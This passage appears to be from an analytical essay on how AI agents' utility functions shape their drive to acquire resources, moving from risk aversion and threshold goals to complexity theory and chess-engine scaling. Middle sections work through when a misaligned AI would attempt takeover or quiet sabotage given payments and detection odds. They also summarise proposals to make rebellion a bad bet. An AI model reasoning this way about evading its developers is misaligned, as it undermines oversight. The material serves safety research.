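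Suppose an agent can either keep 1% of all resources for certain or take a gamble with a 10% chance of everything and a 90% chance of nothing. A linear agent values the gamble at 0.10 and the certain option at 0.01, so it gambles. The agent with the bounded function values the gamble at about 0.10 and the certain option at about 0.91, so it declines. The table adds the other shapes and gives the lowest chance of getting everything at which each agent would gamble. Units of utility are arbitrary, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

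| Utility function | 1% for certain | 10% chance of everything | Gambles if the chance of everything is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: R | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1% |
| Logarithmic: ln(1 + R/0.001) | 2.40 | 0.69 | 35% |
| Bounded: R/(R + 0.001) | 0.91 | 0.10 | 91% |
| Threshold at 0.1% of resources | 1 | 0.10 | Never gambles |
| Threshold at 5% of resources | 0 | 0.10 | 0% |

Human preferences often look concave. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn suggest in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) that most people would rather be certain of having power over one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of power over ten lives. An agent whose utility is linear in the number of lives it controls would be indifferent between the two.

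The threshold agent that needs 0.1% of all resources already has enough, so it refuses any gamble that could leave it with less than 0.1%. The one that needs 5% gains nothing from keeping its 1%, so it gambles at any odds. A threshold goal makes an agent cautious only when the agent can be sure of meeting it, and until then the agent may be more reckless than a linear one. The bounded agent would also take the gamble if it needed more than 10% of all resources to get halfway to its ceiling.

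An agent that refuses a gamble may still want more resources if it can get them safely, and how many it wants depends on the price. The marginal utility of resources is 1/(R + 0.001) for the logarithmic agent and 0.001/(R + 0.001)² for the bounded one. When the price falls, the logarithmic agent's demand therefore grows far more than the bounded agent's, much as demand differed between agents A and B in the earlier example.

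*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026) proposes that advanced alien societies may have no incentive to colonise whole galaxies, which would explain why nobody has seen any sign of them. Vallstrom counts returns as diminishing if they grow more slowly than every root of the amount invested (the square root, the cube root and so on). Logarithmic returns meet this definition, and Vallstrom cites research in which life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income.

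But a logarithm can grow a lot when its input grows enormously. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that humanity could reach between 10^18 and 10^20 stars. If utility is the logarithm of the number of stars, each tenfold increase is worth the same, so going from one star to 10^18 is worth 18 times as much as going from one to ten. A society with that utility function would have a good reason to expand if expansion took few resources. Vallstrom's conclusion holds only if the utility function levels off or expansion continues to take a lot of resources.

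### Making rebellion a bad bet

*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes training AI systems to have bounded utility in resources, as a safeguard in case they turn out to be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). It recommends the function u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where w is the agent's wealth in dollars and α controls how quickly utility levels off. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, because the agent's attitude to a gamble of a given size stays the same as the agent gets richer.

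Suppose a misaligned AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and will end up with nothing if it fails. A linear agent would demand more than half the universe in return for cooperating. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that an AI with α = 0.01 would cooperate for about $394, even if it thought there was only a 51% chance that people would keep their promise to pay. If it were 90% sure of payment, about $81 would be enough. In general, if p is the chance of a successful takeover and q is the chance of payment, the payment has to exceed −(1/α) × ln(1 − p/q). If q is no larger than p, no payment is enough, so paying for cooperation fails with an AI that is very confident of winning.

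The utility function can also level off too quickly. An agent with a much higher α would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, because $10 gives it nearly all the utility it can get. If α is one millionth, the agent's utility is almost linear for gambles of around $1,000, and the price of cooperation rises to about $3.9 million. Thornley and MacAskill think even that could be affordable for a superintelligent worker.

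There is some evidence that training can produce preferences of this kind. Thornley and MacAskill report that in initial experiments, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, including Thornley, trained models on a written description of a character with constant absolute risk aversion. These models did about as well on a benchmark as models trained directly on its format, and for two of the four models tested, the method generalised better to unfamiliar cases. Nobody can safely train or test a model on a real opportunity to take over the world, so its behaviour in that case, the most important one, can only be extrapolated.

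An agent whose utility has nearly levelled off has little to gain from more resources, but it can still lose a lot. Thornley and MacAskill warn that their risk-averse AI would care a great deal about catastrophes. If it valued only human welfare, it might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly make people much better off but slightly raise the risk of a hellish future. Such an agent might also use a lot of resources to protect what it has.

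### Spending everything on certainty

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that even an agent with a threshold goal could consume everything within reach. An AI told to make at least one million paperclips can't be certain it has done so, because its senses and memories could be wrong. Making one more paperclip very slightly raises the probability that it has reached the target. If making it has no downside, a maximiser makes it, then applies the same reasoning to the next one. Whoever set the goal probably expected the AI to build a factory, make the million paperclips and stop.

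An AI asked for exactly one million paperclips could still keep acquiring resources. It would stop making paperclips but, like the agent whose goal was exactly 32, it could keep checking them, or build more computers to look for some way it might have failed. The same is true if it is asked for anything between 999,000 and 1,001,000, because it still could not be certain that it had succeeded.

Bostrom used the term "infrastructure profusion" for an outcome in which an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into infrastructure for some goal, and so prevents people from using them for anything they value. This could happen even with an AI that took control of its own reward signal and set it to the maximum, because the AI could still use resources to build backup systems and defences that kept the signal there. Bostrom had in mind an agent too powerful for anyone to stop, and he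 allowed that a penalty for large side effects, or an unusual motivation system, might prevent the outcome. He also discussed agents that accept any good enough plan, which changes how an agent chooses plans without changing its goal.

An agent's reason to keep making spares depends on how much each new one raises the chance of achieving the goal. If each spare independently has a probability p of achieving it, the probability that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The nth spare adds p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) to that probability. The table shows the case where p is 0.9.

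| Number of spares | Probability that at least one succeeds | Added by the last spare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 6 | 0.999999 | 0.000009 |
| 12 | 0.999999999999 | 0.000000000009 |

The gains in this formula shrink much faster than logarithmic returns, although Vallstrom uses it as an example of them. A probability cannot exceed 1, whereas a logarithm keeps growing. What does grow logarithmically is the number of spares an agent would want as the utility lost on each one falls. If success adds one unit of utility and each spare subtracts a millionth of a unit, the agent stops at six, because a seventh would add less than it subtracts. If each spare subtracts a millionth of that amount, the agent stops at 12. For the agent to want 10^55 spares, as many as the paperclips in Arbital's estimate of what the reachable stars could supply, the amount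 subtracted would have to be smaller than a decimal point followed by about 10^55 zeros and a nine.

Bostrom's argument requires the downside of using more resources to be almost exactly zero. Using up materials has no downside for an agent that wants only its million paperclips, because it has no other use for steel or stars. But if each extra spare adds a one in a billion chance that somebody will retaliate and ruin the whole project, the agent stops after nine spares. Bostrom's assumption about the agent's power matters so much because an agent that nobody could oppose would not face this risk.

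The argument also holds only if the agent has no other goal that expansion would harm. Suppose the agent prefers to leave its surroundings alone, and each spare violates this preference by a trillionth of a unit. It stops at 12 spares, just as it would if each spare carried a direct penalty of a trillionth of a unit. A second goal that merely requires resources would not restrain the agent, because it would give the agent another reason to acquire them.

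Finally, resources have to be able to reduce the doubt. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that it has made too few paperclips, and that each recount would independently catch a shortfall 99% of the time. One satisfactory recount reduces its doubt to about 0.1%, and a second to about 0.001%. But if there is also a one in a million chance that there are too few paperclips and the camera is stuck on a reading of one million, counting again with the same camera cannot remove that possibility, because the reading would be the same either way. Similarly, if there is a one in a thousand chance that the agent has misunderstood what a paperclip is, and every spare copies the mistake, no number of spares will raise the probability of success above 0.999.

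More thought or a better camera might reduce these doubts, so an agent that has them may still want more resources. How far the doubts can be reduced depends on the goal. If the goal is to prove a theorem, a machine-checked proof can remove most of the doubt with few resources. An agent that suspects its whole experience is a hallucination may have no way to test the suspicion, in which case more computers would not help.

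Checking is also useful only if the agent can act on the answer. An agent that wants a million paperclips to exist at midnight tonight may recount them all evening, but after midnight it cannot change whether it succeeded, so it has no reason to keep counting unless it also cares about knowing whether it did. It might still seize a lot of resources before midnight. Gallow's milk-delivering agent has no deadline. It wants to deliver the milk as soon as possible, but if the first delivery failed, a late one would still be better than none, so it has a reason to keep checking after it seems to have finished.

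Goals that must stay achieved for ever create more work. To keep the chance of losing its paperclips over a billion years below 1%, an agent needs a yearly risk below about one in 100 billion. Even this may take few resources. If a threat arrives every year, and each layer of defence independently stops 90% of threats, 11 layers are enough. This calculation works for threats like meteorites. If a rival studied the defences and built stronger weapons, the layers would no longer fail independently, and the agent might have to keep building.

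### One insatiable want among many

The agents discussed so far have mostly had a single goal, but people have many, and AI systems may too. Bostrom and colleagues call values "resource-satiable" if a small fraction of the resources in a very rich world would satisfy them almost completely. They calculate that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output could give everyone an income of $40,000 a year. Insatiable values are open-ended, such as wanting as many paperclips as possible.

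A weak but satiable value can be largely satisfied in a rich world. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares mostly about people's wish to eat meat and only slightly about animals. In a poor society, the planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. As society gets richer, cheap meat matters less, and eventually the planner's slight concern for animals is enough reason to discourage factory farming. A planner with no concern for animals would never discourage it. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that in a world of great plenty, making sure generosity isn't zero matters more than raising its average level. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the symbol mathematicians use for a tiny quantity.

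In *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a single insatiable desire makes an agent insatiable overall, even if its other desires are easily met. A person's desire for oxygen is satiable, since hardly anyone stockpiles canisters of it, but the same person's desire to make the world better may never be satisfied. Similarly, an AI might satisfy most of its goals with the output of one nuclear power station, but one goal that more resources would always advance would give it a use for the rest of the universe. They add that one goal the AI can never be certain of achieving, or one thing it wants to defend forever, would have the same effect.

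They also argue that an AI with more complicated goals is more likely to have at least one that is hard to satisfy. The formula for spares works here too. If an AI has 50 independent wants, each with a 5% chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one is insatiable is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. But having more wants also makes it more likely that at least one conflicts with taking everything.

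A simple model shows what a single insatiable want does and does not change. An agent spends a share S of all resources on its satiable wants and a share I on an insatiable one. Its total utility is:

**U = (1 − w) × S/(S + k) + w × I**

Suppose w, the weight of the insatiable want, is one millionth, and k, the share of all resources that would half satisfy the satiable wants, is one ten-billionth. If the agent controls everything, it does best by spending 1% on the satiable wants and 99% on the insatiable one. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nearly all the resources can go to a want with almost no weight.

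But the agent would not risk much to get them. If it controls only 1% of all resources, it uses them all on its satiable wants and has a utility of about 0.999999. Controlling everything would add less than a millionth, so the agent would refuse any gamble with more than about a one in a million chance of leaving it with nothing. If the insatiable want had a weight of one tenth instead, the agent would accept a risk of almost 10%. The agent has a use for free resources because it has an insatiable want, but the weight of that want determines how much it will risk or give up to get them.

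The same comparison applies to sparing the Earth. If an AI can reach at least 10^18 stars and values them equally, the Sun accounts for at most 10^−18 of what the AI would gain from using them all. A tiny concern for people could outweigh that. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such an AI would not lose much by leaving us alone, but it would lose something, so it would need some reason to do it. They compare our position with that of chimpanzees. Many people care about chimpanzees, but enough people care more about land and wood that chimpanzees still lose their habitat.

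To spare humanity, an AI would probably have to give up more than the Sun's share of the stars. Its expansion would begin on Earth, so sparing the planet could delay everything else, and the people it spared might build a rival superintelligence. Even an AI that would be satisfied with a few solar systems might ruin the Earth while acquiring them. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI that wanted to keep humanity around would do so in a way we would like. The disagreement with the more hopeful view therefore depends on whether an AI would care at all about what people want, and whether it would care enough to accept the delay and danger as well as the loss of one star.

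### Satisfying the wants that cost little

If some of an AI's unwanted preferences take few resources to satisfy, its developers could simply satisfy them. Alex Mallen makes this argument in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (March 2026), written for the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. The main example is an AI that wants high scores from its training process. Developers could give it a perfect score and calculate the resulting update to the model without deploying the updated version, which would take few resources. Mallen compares such preferences with hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat, so stable societies let people get food without doing either.

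Mallen proposes a way to work out how much to pay:

1. Choose a task, and fix a neutral outcome that the AI will get if the developers catch it undermining their control.
2. Choose a target level of satisfaction, such as 0.99.
3. Use honest experiments to find a payment that the AI values as much as a 99% chance of its favourite cheap outcome, with the neutral outcome otherwise.
4. Repeat this for different tasks. During deployment, make the payment whenever the AI appears to be cooperating, perhaps with a bonus for good work.

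If the neutral outcome has a utility of 0 and the AI's favourite outcome among those that need few resources has a utility of 1, the payment is worth 0.99. An AI that wants only such outcomes would rebel only if its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep paying. If it were 90% confident that they would, it would need about an 89% chance of success. An unpaid AI with nothing to lose might rebel with a much lower chance of success.

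Mallen expects other benefits. An AI would have a reason to reveal its easily satisfied wants, since developers could then satisfy them. Outsiders would also find the AI harder to bribe. Satisfying these wants might also improve work that is hard to check, such as research on AI safety. An AI that wants high scores has a reason to produce research that looks good to the grader. If it already has its score, any wish to help may have more influence on what it does. Mallen adds that satisfying an AI's wants would set a precedent for cooperation with later systems, and that people may owe it to the AI anyway.

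Finding out what an AI wants is perhaps the biggest obstacle. Mallen tried the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which could choose either a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for doing a task well, or a 90% chance of whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one of two trials the model reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it chose neither. It generally denied having such preferences. Mallen is unsure how much to believe these denials, partly because the model's summarised reasoning suggested that it thought it should disown such preferences. An AI might also doubt that developers would keep their promise.

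Payment could also make an AI less useful, because the desire for a high score may be what keeps it working after its code has failed the tests ten times. Developers could retrain it to try harder, but Mallen worries that it might then stop being satisfied with small payments. Satisfying an AI also hinders safety research, because it leaves researchers fewer natural examples of misbehaviour to learn from. Developers might also attribute strange behaviour to a harmless want when the cause is something worse.

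The most serious problem is an AI that also has ambitious wants. Mallen gives the example of an AI whose motivation is 90% satisfiable with few resources and 10% ambitious and misaligned. Once developers satisfy the 90%, the remaining 10% largely determines what the AI tries to do, but the AI still has a strong reason not to get caught. If the percentages are shares of utility, the AI already has 0.9, so it would attempt a takeover that risked everything only if its chance of success were above 90%. Quiet sabotage is more tempting, because an act that raised the chance of achieving the ambitious goal by five percentage points would be worth 0.005 to the AI, and it would go ahead if the chance of getting caught and losing the 0.9 were below about 0.6%.

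Thornley and MacAskill prefer to pay AI systems in money or computing time for a related reason. An AI paid in points might value points in a way that levels off quickly and still value paperclips without limit. They expect that training an AI to be risk-averse about real resources would, if it worked, limit how much it would risk for its ambitious goal as well as for goals that need few resources, because resources can serve almost any goal.

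Neither kind of payment would restrain an AI that was almost certain it could take over. Mallen describes satiation as a temporary measure for the period when AI systems largely want to help and cannot yet be confident of overpowering their developers. Mallen expects a high risk that AI systems will take control once they are vastly more powerful than humanity, even if their unwanted preferences would take few resources to satisfy.

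## What complexity theory says about extra compute

The earlier examples used invented returns, such as 10 points for each doubling of the number of machines. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, can replace some of these figures with proved ones. It deals with how much performance an agent gets from more compute, the middle slope in the chain from resources to utility.

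Complexity theorists describe a method's running time as the number of steps it takes on a problem of size n. Finding the largest number in a list of n numbers takes about n steps, because the program must check each number once. Comparing every number with every other takes about n² steps. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through n cities, is much harder. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the best exact methods still take roughly 2^n steps, so each extra city roughly doubles the work.

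If a method takes n^k steps on a problem of size n, then 1,000 times more compute multiplies the largest n it can solve by the kth root of 1,000. If it takes 2^n steps, the same increase adds about 10 to the largest n, because 2^10 is about 1,000.

| Running time | Example | Effect of 1,000 times more compute | Starting from size 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | Finding the largest number in a list | 1,000 times the size | 100,000 |
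| n² | Comparing every pair in a list | About 32 times the size | 3,162 |
| n^2.25 | Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers, best possible exponent | About 22 times the size | 2,154 |
| n³ | The same multiplication, textbook method | 10 times the size | 1,000 |
| 2^(n/2) | Subset Sum: do some of n numbers add up to a target? | About 20 more numbers | 120 |
| 2^n | Travelling salesman, exact answer | About 10 more cities | 110 |

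A better algorithm can speed up a computation as much as a lot of extra hardware. In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), the computer scientist Bill Gasarch recounts how OpenAI proved in October 2026 that two n × n tables of numbers can be multiplied in about n^2.25 steps, and in November that no method built from arithmetic operations can have a lower exponent. Ignoring constant factors, going from n³ steps to n^2.25 would divide the work by 1,000 for tables with 10,000 rows. But those factors can be so large that a method with a better exponent is slower on every problem people will ever use it for.

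### One program, four scores

The table measures performance by the largest problem an agent can solve, but an agent may care about something else. Suppose a program solves puzzles by trying every candidate answer. A puzzle of size n has 2^n candidates, and one computer can check 2^50 of them in a day. The agent may care about the largest puzzle the program is sure to solve in a day, or about how many puzzles of size 50 it solves in that time. It may also care about the program's chance of solving, within a day, one puzzle of size 60 that has a single correct answer. Or the candidates for that puzzle may differ in quality, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent may want the best one the program can find in a day.

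| Score | One computer | 1,000 computers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest puzzle solved in a day | 50 | About 60 |
| Puzzles of size 50 solved in a day | 1 | 1,000 |
| Chance of finding the one answer to a puzzle of size 60 | 0.1% | 98% |
| Average quality of the best candidate found | Within 10^−15 of perfect | Within 10^−18 of perfect |

An agent that wants to solve ever larger puzzles is like agent A in the earlier example, because it gains the same amount each time it doubles its computers. An agent that counts solved puzzles is like agent D as long as unsolved puzzles remain. The agent with one puzzle to solve gets steady returns up to 1,024 computers and nothing after that. The agent that wants a good candidate gets almost all the value it can from its first computer.

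The method takes exponential time in all four cases. Exponential running time makes extra compute nearly useless only if the score depends on the size of the problem.

### Problems that end with a checked answer

For some goals, a program can check whether it has finished. Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. With three billion users there are about 10^2,229 groups of 300, and no known method for general networks is much faster than trying them all. But given 300 names, a computer can check the 44,850 friendships between them almost at once.

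The list of names is a certificate, which is evidence that lets a computer check quickly that the answer is yes. Complexity theorists call a running time polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and they usually treat this as the boundary between practical and impractical methods. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP itself. Tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete, including this one. Whether P equals NP is the question of whether every problem in NP can also be solved in polynomial time.

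A goal of this kind saturates sharply once the agent has a certificate. The paperclip maker in the previous section could keep doubting its count. But an agent with a list of 300 friends can remove nearly all its doubt with little compute by repeating the check on several unrelated machines, and it has no use for a second list.

If no such group exists, nobody knows a general way to prove it with a short certificate, so the agent may have to rule out all 10^2,229 groups. Having 1,000 times more compute would help only as much as cutting that number to 10^2,226. The same goal can therefore take one second of computing or more than the universe could supply, and the agent may not know in advance which.

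### Estimates and endless digits

A random-sampling estimate has no such finishing point. An agent can estimate pi by scattering points at random over a square and counting how many fall inside an inscribed quarter circle. The typical error is about 1.64 divided by the square root of the number of points. An error of 0.01 takes about 27,000 points, an error of 0.001 takes 2.7 million, and each further decimal digit takes 100 times as many. The agent gains about one and a half digits from 1,000 times more compute.

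When each extra correct digit of an estimate takes 100 times as many sample points, how many digits an agent will pursue depends on how it values accuracy. If it loses one unit of utility per unit of error, cutting the error from 0.01 to 0.001 gains it 0.009 units, and cutting it again to 0.0001 gains only another 0.0009. If it values every correct digit equally, each new digit adds the same utility but still takes 100 times as many points. Only the second objective is open-ended, and even an agent with that objective will stop early unless each point uses extremely few resources.

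Pi is better calculated with series than by sampling. The running time of the best series grows only slightly faster than the number of digits, so 1,000 times more compute yields several hundred times as many digits. Because the digits never end and each takes only slightly more work than the last, Bostrom's pi calculator has an objective that is close to linear in compute. It is hard to find a purely mental task with a stronger reason for unlimited acquisition, and that reason doesn't depend on the task being difficult.

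### Where approximation becomes hard

Many practical goals have a best possible result, such as the shortest route, and an agent may settle for something close to it. Complexity theorists have found that for some problems, getting within a certain distance of the best result is very easy, but getting any closer is as hard as solving the problem exactly.

The standard example uses logical formulas made of clauses. Each clause contains three different variables or their opposites, as in "A or B or not C". An assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies a clause if it makes at least one of the three parts true. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment satisfies every clause, and MAX-3SAT is to find an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible.

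Setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, because a clause fails only if all three of its parts are false, which happens one time in eight. In 2001, Johan Håstad published a proof that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on 7/8, even from 87.5% to 87.6%, is NP-hard. This holds even for formulas where some assignment satisfies every clause.

If an agent values each satisfied clause equally, then in the formula with 8,000 clauses it can get at least 87.5% of its maximum utility by tossing coins. It has little use for more compute after that, because more compute could add at most the remaining 12.5%. An agent that needs every clause satisfied, perhaps because each one describes a condition that a computer chip must meet, gets no utility from satisfying 7,000, so it has a strong reason to keep searching.

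How close an efficient method can get to the best answer depends on the problem. In Max Cut, the points of a network must be divided into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Dividing them at random cuts half the links on average, and a 1995 method based on semidefinite programming guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI proved in October 2026, makes it NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming on a whole range of problems. Another problem asks for the fewest points that together touch every link in a network. According to Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026), even if no point has more than three links, a polynomial-time method that always came within less than a factor of 145/144 of the best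 answer, or about 0.7%, would prove that P equals NP, so nobody should expect to find one.

There may be a wide gap between what is easy to achieve and the proved barrier, and nobody knows what is possible within it. A method from 1976 always finds a traveling salesman tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, provided that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) describes a 2020 improvement that reduced this factor by 10^−36. Nathan Klein, one of the improvement's inventors, suspects the true limit is 4/3.

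### Problems without a last one

Some agents might want to solve problems in general, without caring which. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that enough extra computing time would always let such an agent solve more problems. Their time hierarchy theorem implies, for example, that a computer can solve some problems in about n³ steps that no method can solve in n², where n is the length of the input. In its modern form, the theorem applies to any two reasonable running times f(n) and g(n) if f(n) grows faster than g(n) × log g(n).

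The proof constructs a problem that no program can always solve within n² steps, where n is the length of the input. The input is the text of a program, and the task is to run that program on its own text for n² steps and give the opposite of its answer. Suppose some program Q could always solve this problem within n² steps. When Q receives its own text, the correct answer is by definition the opposite of Q's answer, so Q is wrong. But a slower program can solve the problem, because imitating another program for n² steps takes only slightly longer than n² steps. (A full proof adds some padding to deal with short programs.) The same construction works for n³, n⁴ and every larger running time, so there are always further problems that can be solved only with more time.

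Few agents would care about a problem invented to defeat fast programs, but the time hierarchy theorem also has consequences for more natural problems. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein used it to show, without any unproved assumption, that perfect play in a version of chess on an n × n board takes exponential time. Because the theorem compares rates of growth, it can't be used to estimate how many more problems an agent could solve with 1,000 times more compute. And if each new problem is worth half as much to the agent as the one before, the agent's utility levels off no matter how many it solves.

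Some well-defined questions cannot be answered with any amount of compute. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, following rules that depend on which of its n states it is in. The busy beaver value for n is the largest number of steps taken by any n-state machine that starts from a blank tape and eventually stops. With two symbols, the values for one to five states are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. No program can compute the value for every n. If one could, it could also tell whether any given machine ever stops, by running the machine for that many steps and checking whether it was still going. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all machines.

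An agent that wants the busy beaver value for 1,000 states is looking for the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with that many states can take before stopping, when started on a blank tape. It can run machines for longer and longer, and each one that stops after a record number of steps proves that the value is at least that large. But the agent has no general way to tell whether the machines still running will ever stop. Searching for a proof may not help either, because for machines with enough states the value cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. The agent can never rule out that more compute would improve its answer, so how much it will give up for more depends on its own estimate of the chance of progress.

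### What depends on P and NP

Whether P equals NP was still an open question on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow wrote about it on Computational Complexity. Most computer scientists believe the two differ, according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both proved an algebraic counterpart of this belief in November. Scott Aaronson wrote that week that a proof of P ≠ NP now seems not far off. Fortnow disagrees, arguing in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algebraic result gives no technique for handling the full power of ordinary computation.

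Fewer claims about extra compute depend on the answer than one might expect.

| Claim | Does it depend on P ≠ NP? |
|---|---|
| Coin tosses satisfy 7/8 of the clauses on average | No |
| Guaranteeing more than 7/8 is NP-hard | No |
| No polynomial-time method guarantees more than 7/8 | Yes |
| No polynomial-time method always finds 300 mutual friends or their equivalent in larger problems | Yes |
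| Each further digit of a sampling estimate takes 100 times as many samples | No |
| More time always makes further problems solvable | No |
| No program computes every busy beaver value | No |

The 2^n in the first table is not on this list because it would not follow from P ≠ NP. A problem can take more than polynomial time but far less than 2^n. Researchers long relied on a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed positive c. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026 with algorithms whose running time grows more slowly than that. Fortnow pointed out on the Computational Complexity blog that OpenAI's algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem or Subset Sum.

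It may offer no practical improvement for 3-SAT either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every assignment on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula large enough for the improvement to matter. Other hypotheses that fell that month had similarly small practical consequences. One was that no method can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero in substantially fewer than n² steps. Josh Alman and Williams (2026) reduced the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. For a list of a billion numbers, this would save less than 2% of the work even if the new method's constant factor were no larger.

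A proof that P equals NP might not change demand for compute, since the polynomial-time method could be too slow to use. If the method were fast, it would change many agents' demand. An agent that needs one hard answer would get it with less hardware and then stop acquiring more, while an agent that wants to solve ever larger problems would get much more from each new machine and might buy more of them.

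### Branwen's objections

Some writers have used complexity theory to argue that powerful AI would change little. Ramez Naam argued that most interesting problems become much harder as they grow, so extra intelligence would help a machine only slightly. Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* breaks this argument into steps and rejects nearly all of them. The steps are that important tasks belong to hard complexity classes, that even the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than others can, and that doing so brings only slightly larger rewards, with small long-term effects.

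Branwen's main objection is that hardness results usually concern the worst case. They apply to methods that must find the exact best answer to every version of a problem, and agents rarely need that. Programs have found provably shortest tours through as many as 85,900 cities, although a method that took 2^n steps would be useless at far smaller sizes. Companies routinely use 3-SAT solvers to check software. The Facebook puzzle is also easier than it looks, because nobody with fewer than 299 friends can belong to the group and a program can search within each remaining person's list of friends. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues more generally that a problem can be NP-hard while any particular instance has some regularity that makes it easy.

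Agents can also accept approximate answers. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. The 1976 method guarantees only a factor of 1.5, but that guarantee has to cover every possible map. Fortnow goes further in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), observing that we are running out of real-world problems, apart from breaking codes, that would still require P = NP.

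Branwen seems right that complexity classes set few useful limits on what AI systems can achieve, but the same evidence weakens some arguments for unlimited acquisition. Suppose an agent needs the shortest tour of 100 cities, and its computer can handle 60 using a method that takes 2^n steps for n cities. With that method, it would need 2^40 times as much compute, or about a trillion computers. With a good practical solver, the computer it has is enough. An agent that spends $1 million on fuel to drive a tour within 0.0474% of the shortest could save at most about $474 by finding the best one. Branwen notes that closing a gap that small can take enormous amounts of computation. A company competing on thin margins might find this worthwhile, but an agent that just wants its parcels delivered would not.

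Easier problems give an agent with an open-ended goal more reason to acquire compute. If an agent wants to plan as many delivery routes as possible, better methods let it plan more routes with each machine, so it has a stronger reason to buy machines at any given price.

Branwen also objects that Naam assumed a fixed amount of hardware. An agent that gets less and less from each machine can acquire more machines, and Branwen suggests that increases of thousands or millions of times could overcome steep running times. This is a strong reply for polynomial methods. With a million times more compute, an agent can solve a problem 1,000 times larger if the method takes n² steps, and 100 times larger if it takes n³. The reply is much weaker for exponential methods, where a million times more compute adds only 20 cities to the problem, and 10^30 times more adds only about 100. An agent with no better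 method would gain little by turning stars into computers.

Agents can also make a problem easier by changing their surroundings. A warehouse robot may navigate worse than a person, but its owners can put barcodes on the floor so that it always knows where it is. Branwen quotes Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of John von Neumann, who hoped to predict all stable processes and control all unstable ones. Barcodes take few resources, but controlling an unstable process like the weather would take many more. *10 quick takes about AGI* gives the example of a superintelligence that can't work out the key to a bitcoin wallet and takes the owner and the computer apart instead. When extra compute stops helping, an agent that cares enough about the result may still have a reason to acquire matter, energy and control over its surroundings.

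## Measured returns to compute in games and sampling

Proofs about running time describe what a method can guarantee on every problem of a given kind. Researchers measure how much extra compute helps in practice by running one program with different amounts of compute, or by comparing programs from different decades. Games suit these comparisons well because any two programs can play each other thousands of times.

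### Chess engines and the Elo scale

The Elo scale predicts the results of games from the difference between two players' ratings. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is:

**1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))**

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A rating lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change any expected score. Stockfish is one of the strongest chess engines (programs that play chess), and Stockfish's developers caution that an engine's rating also depends on which opponents it has faced.

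*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that a neural network was rated 1,658 when it chose moves without looking ahead. With 100,000 searches per move, which took under five seconds on a consumer graphics card, it was rated 3,251. The last tenfold increase in searches added 137 points, far less than the earlier ones. A much smaller version of the network reached only 2,873 with 100,000 searches, about 240 points below the full network with a tenth as many, so extra searching did not make up for less accurate evaluation of positions.

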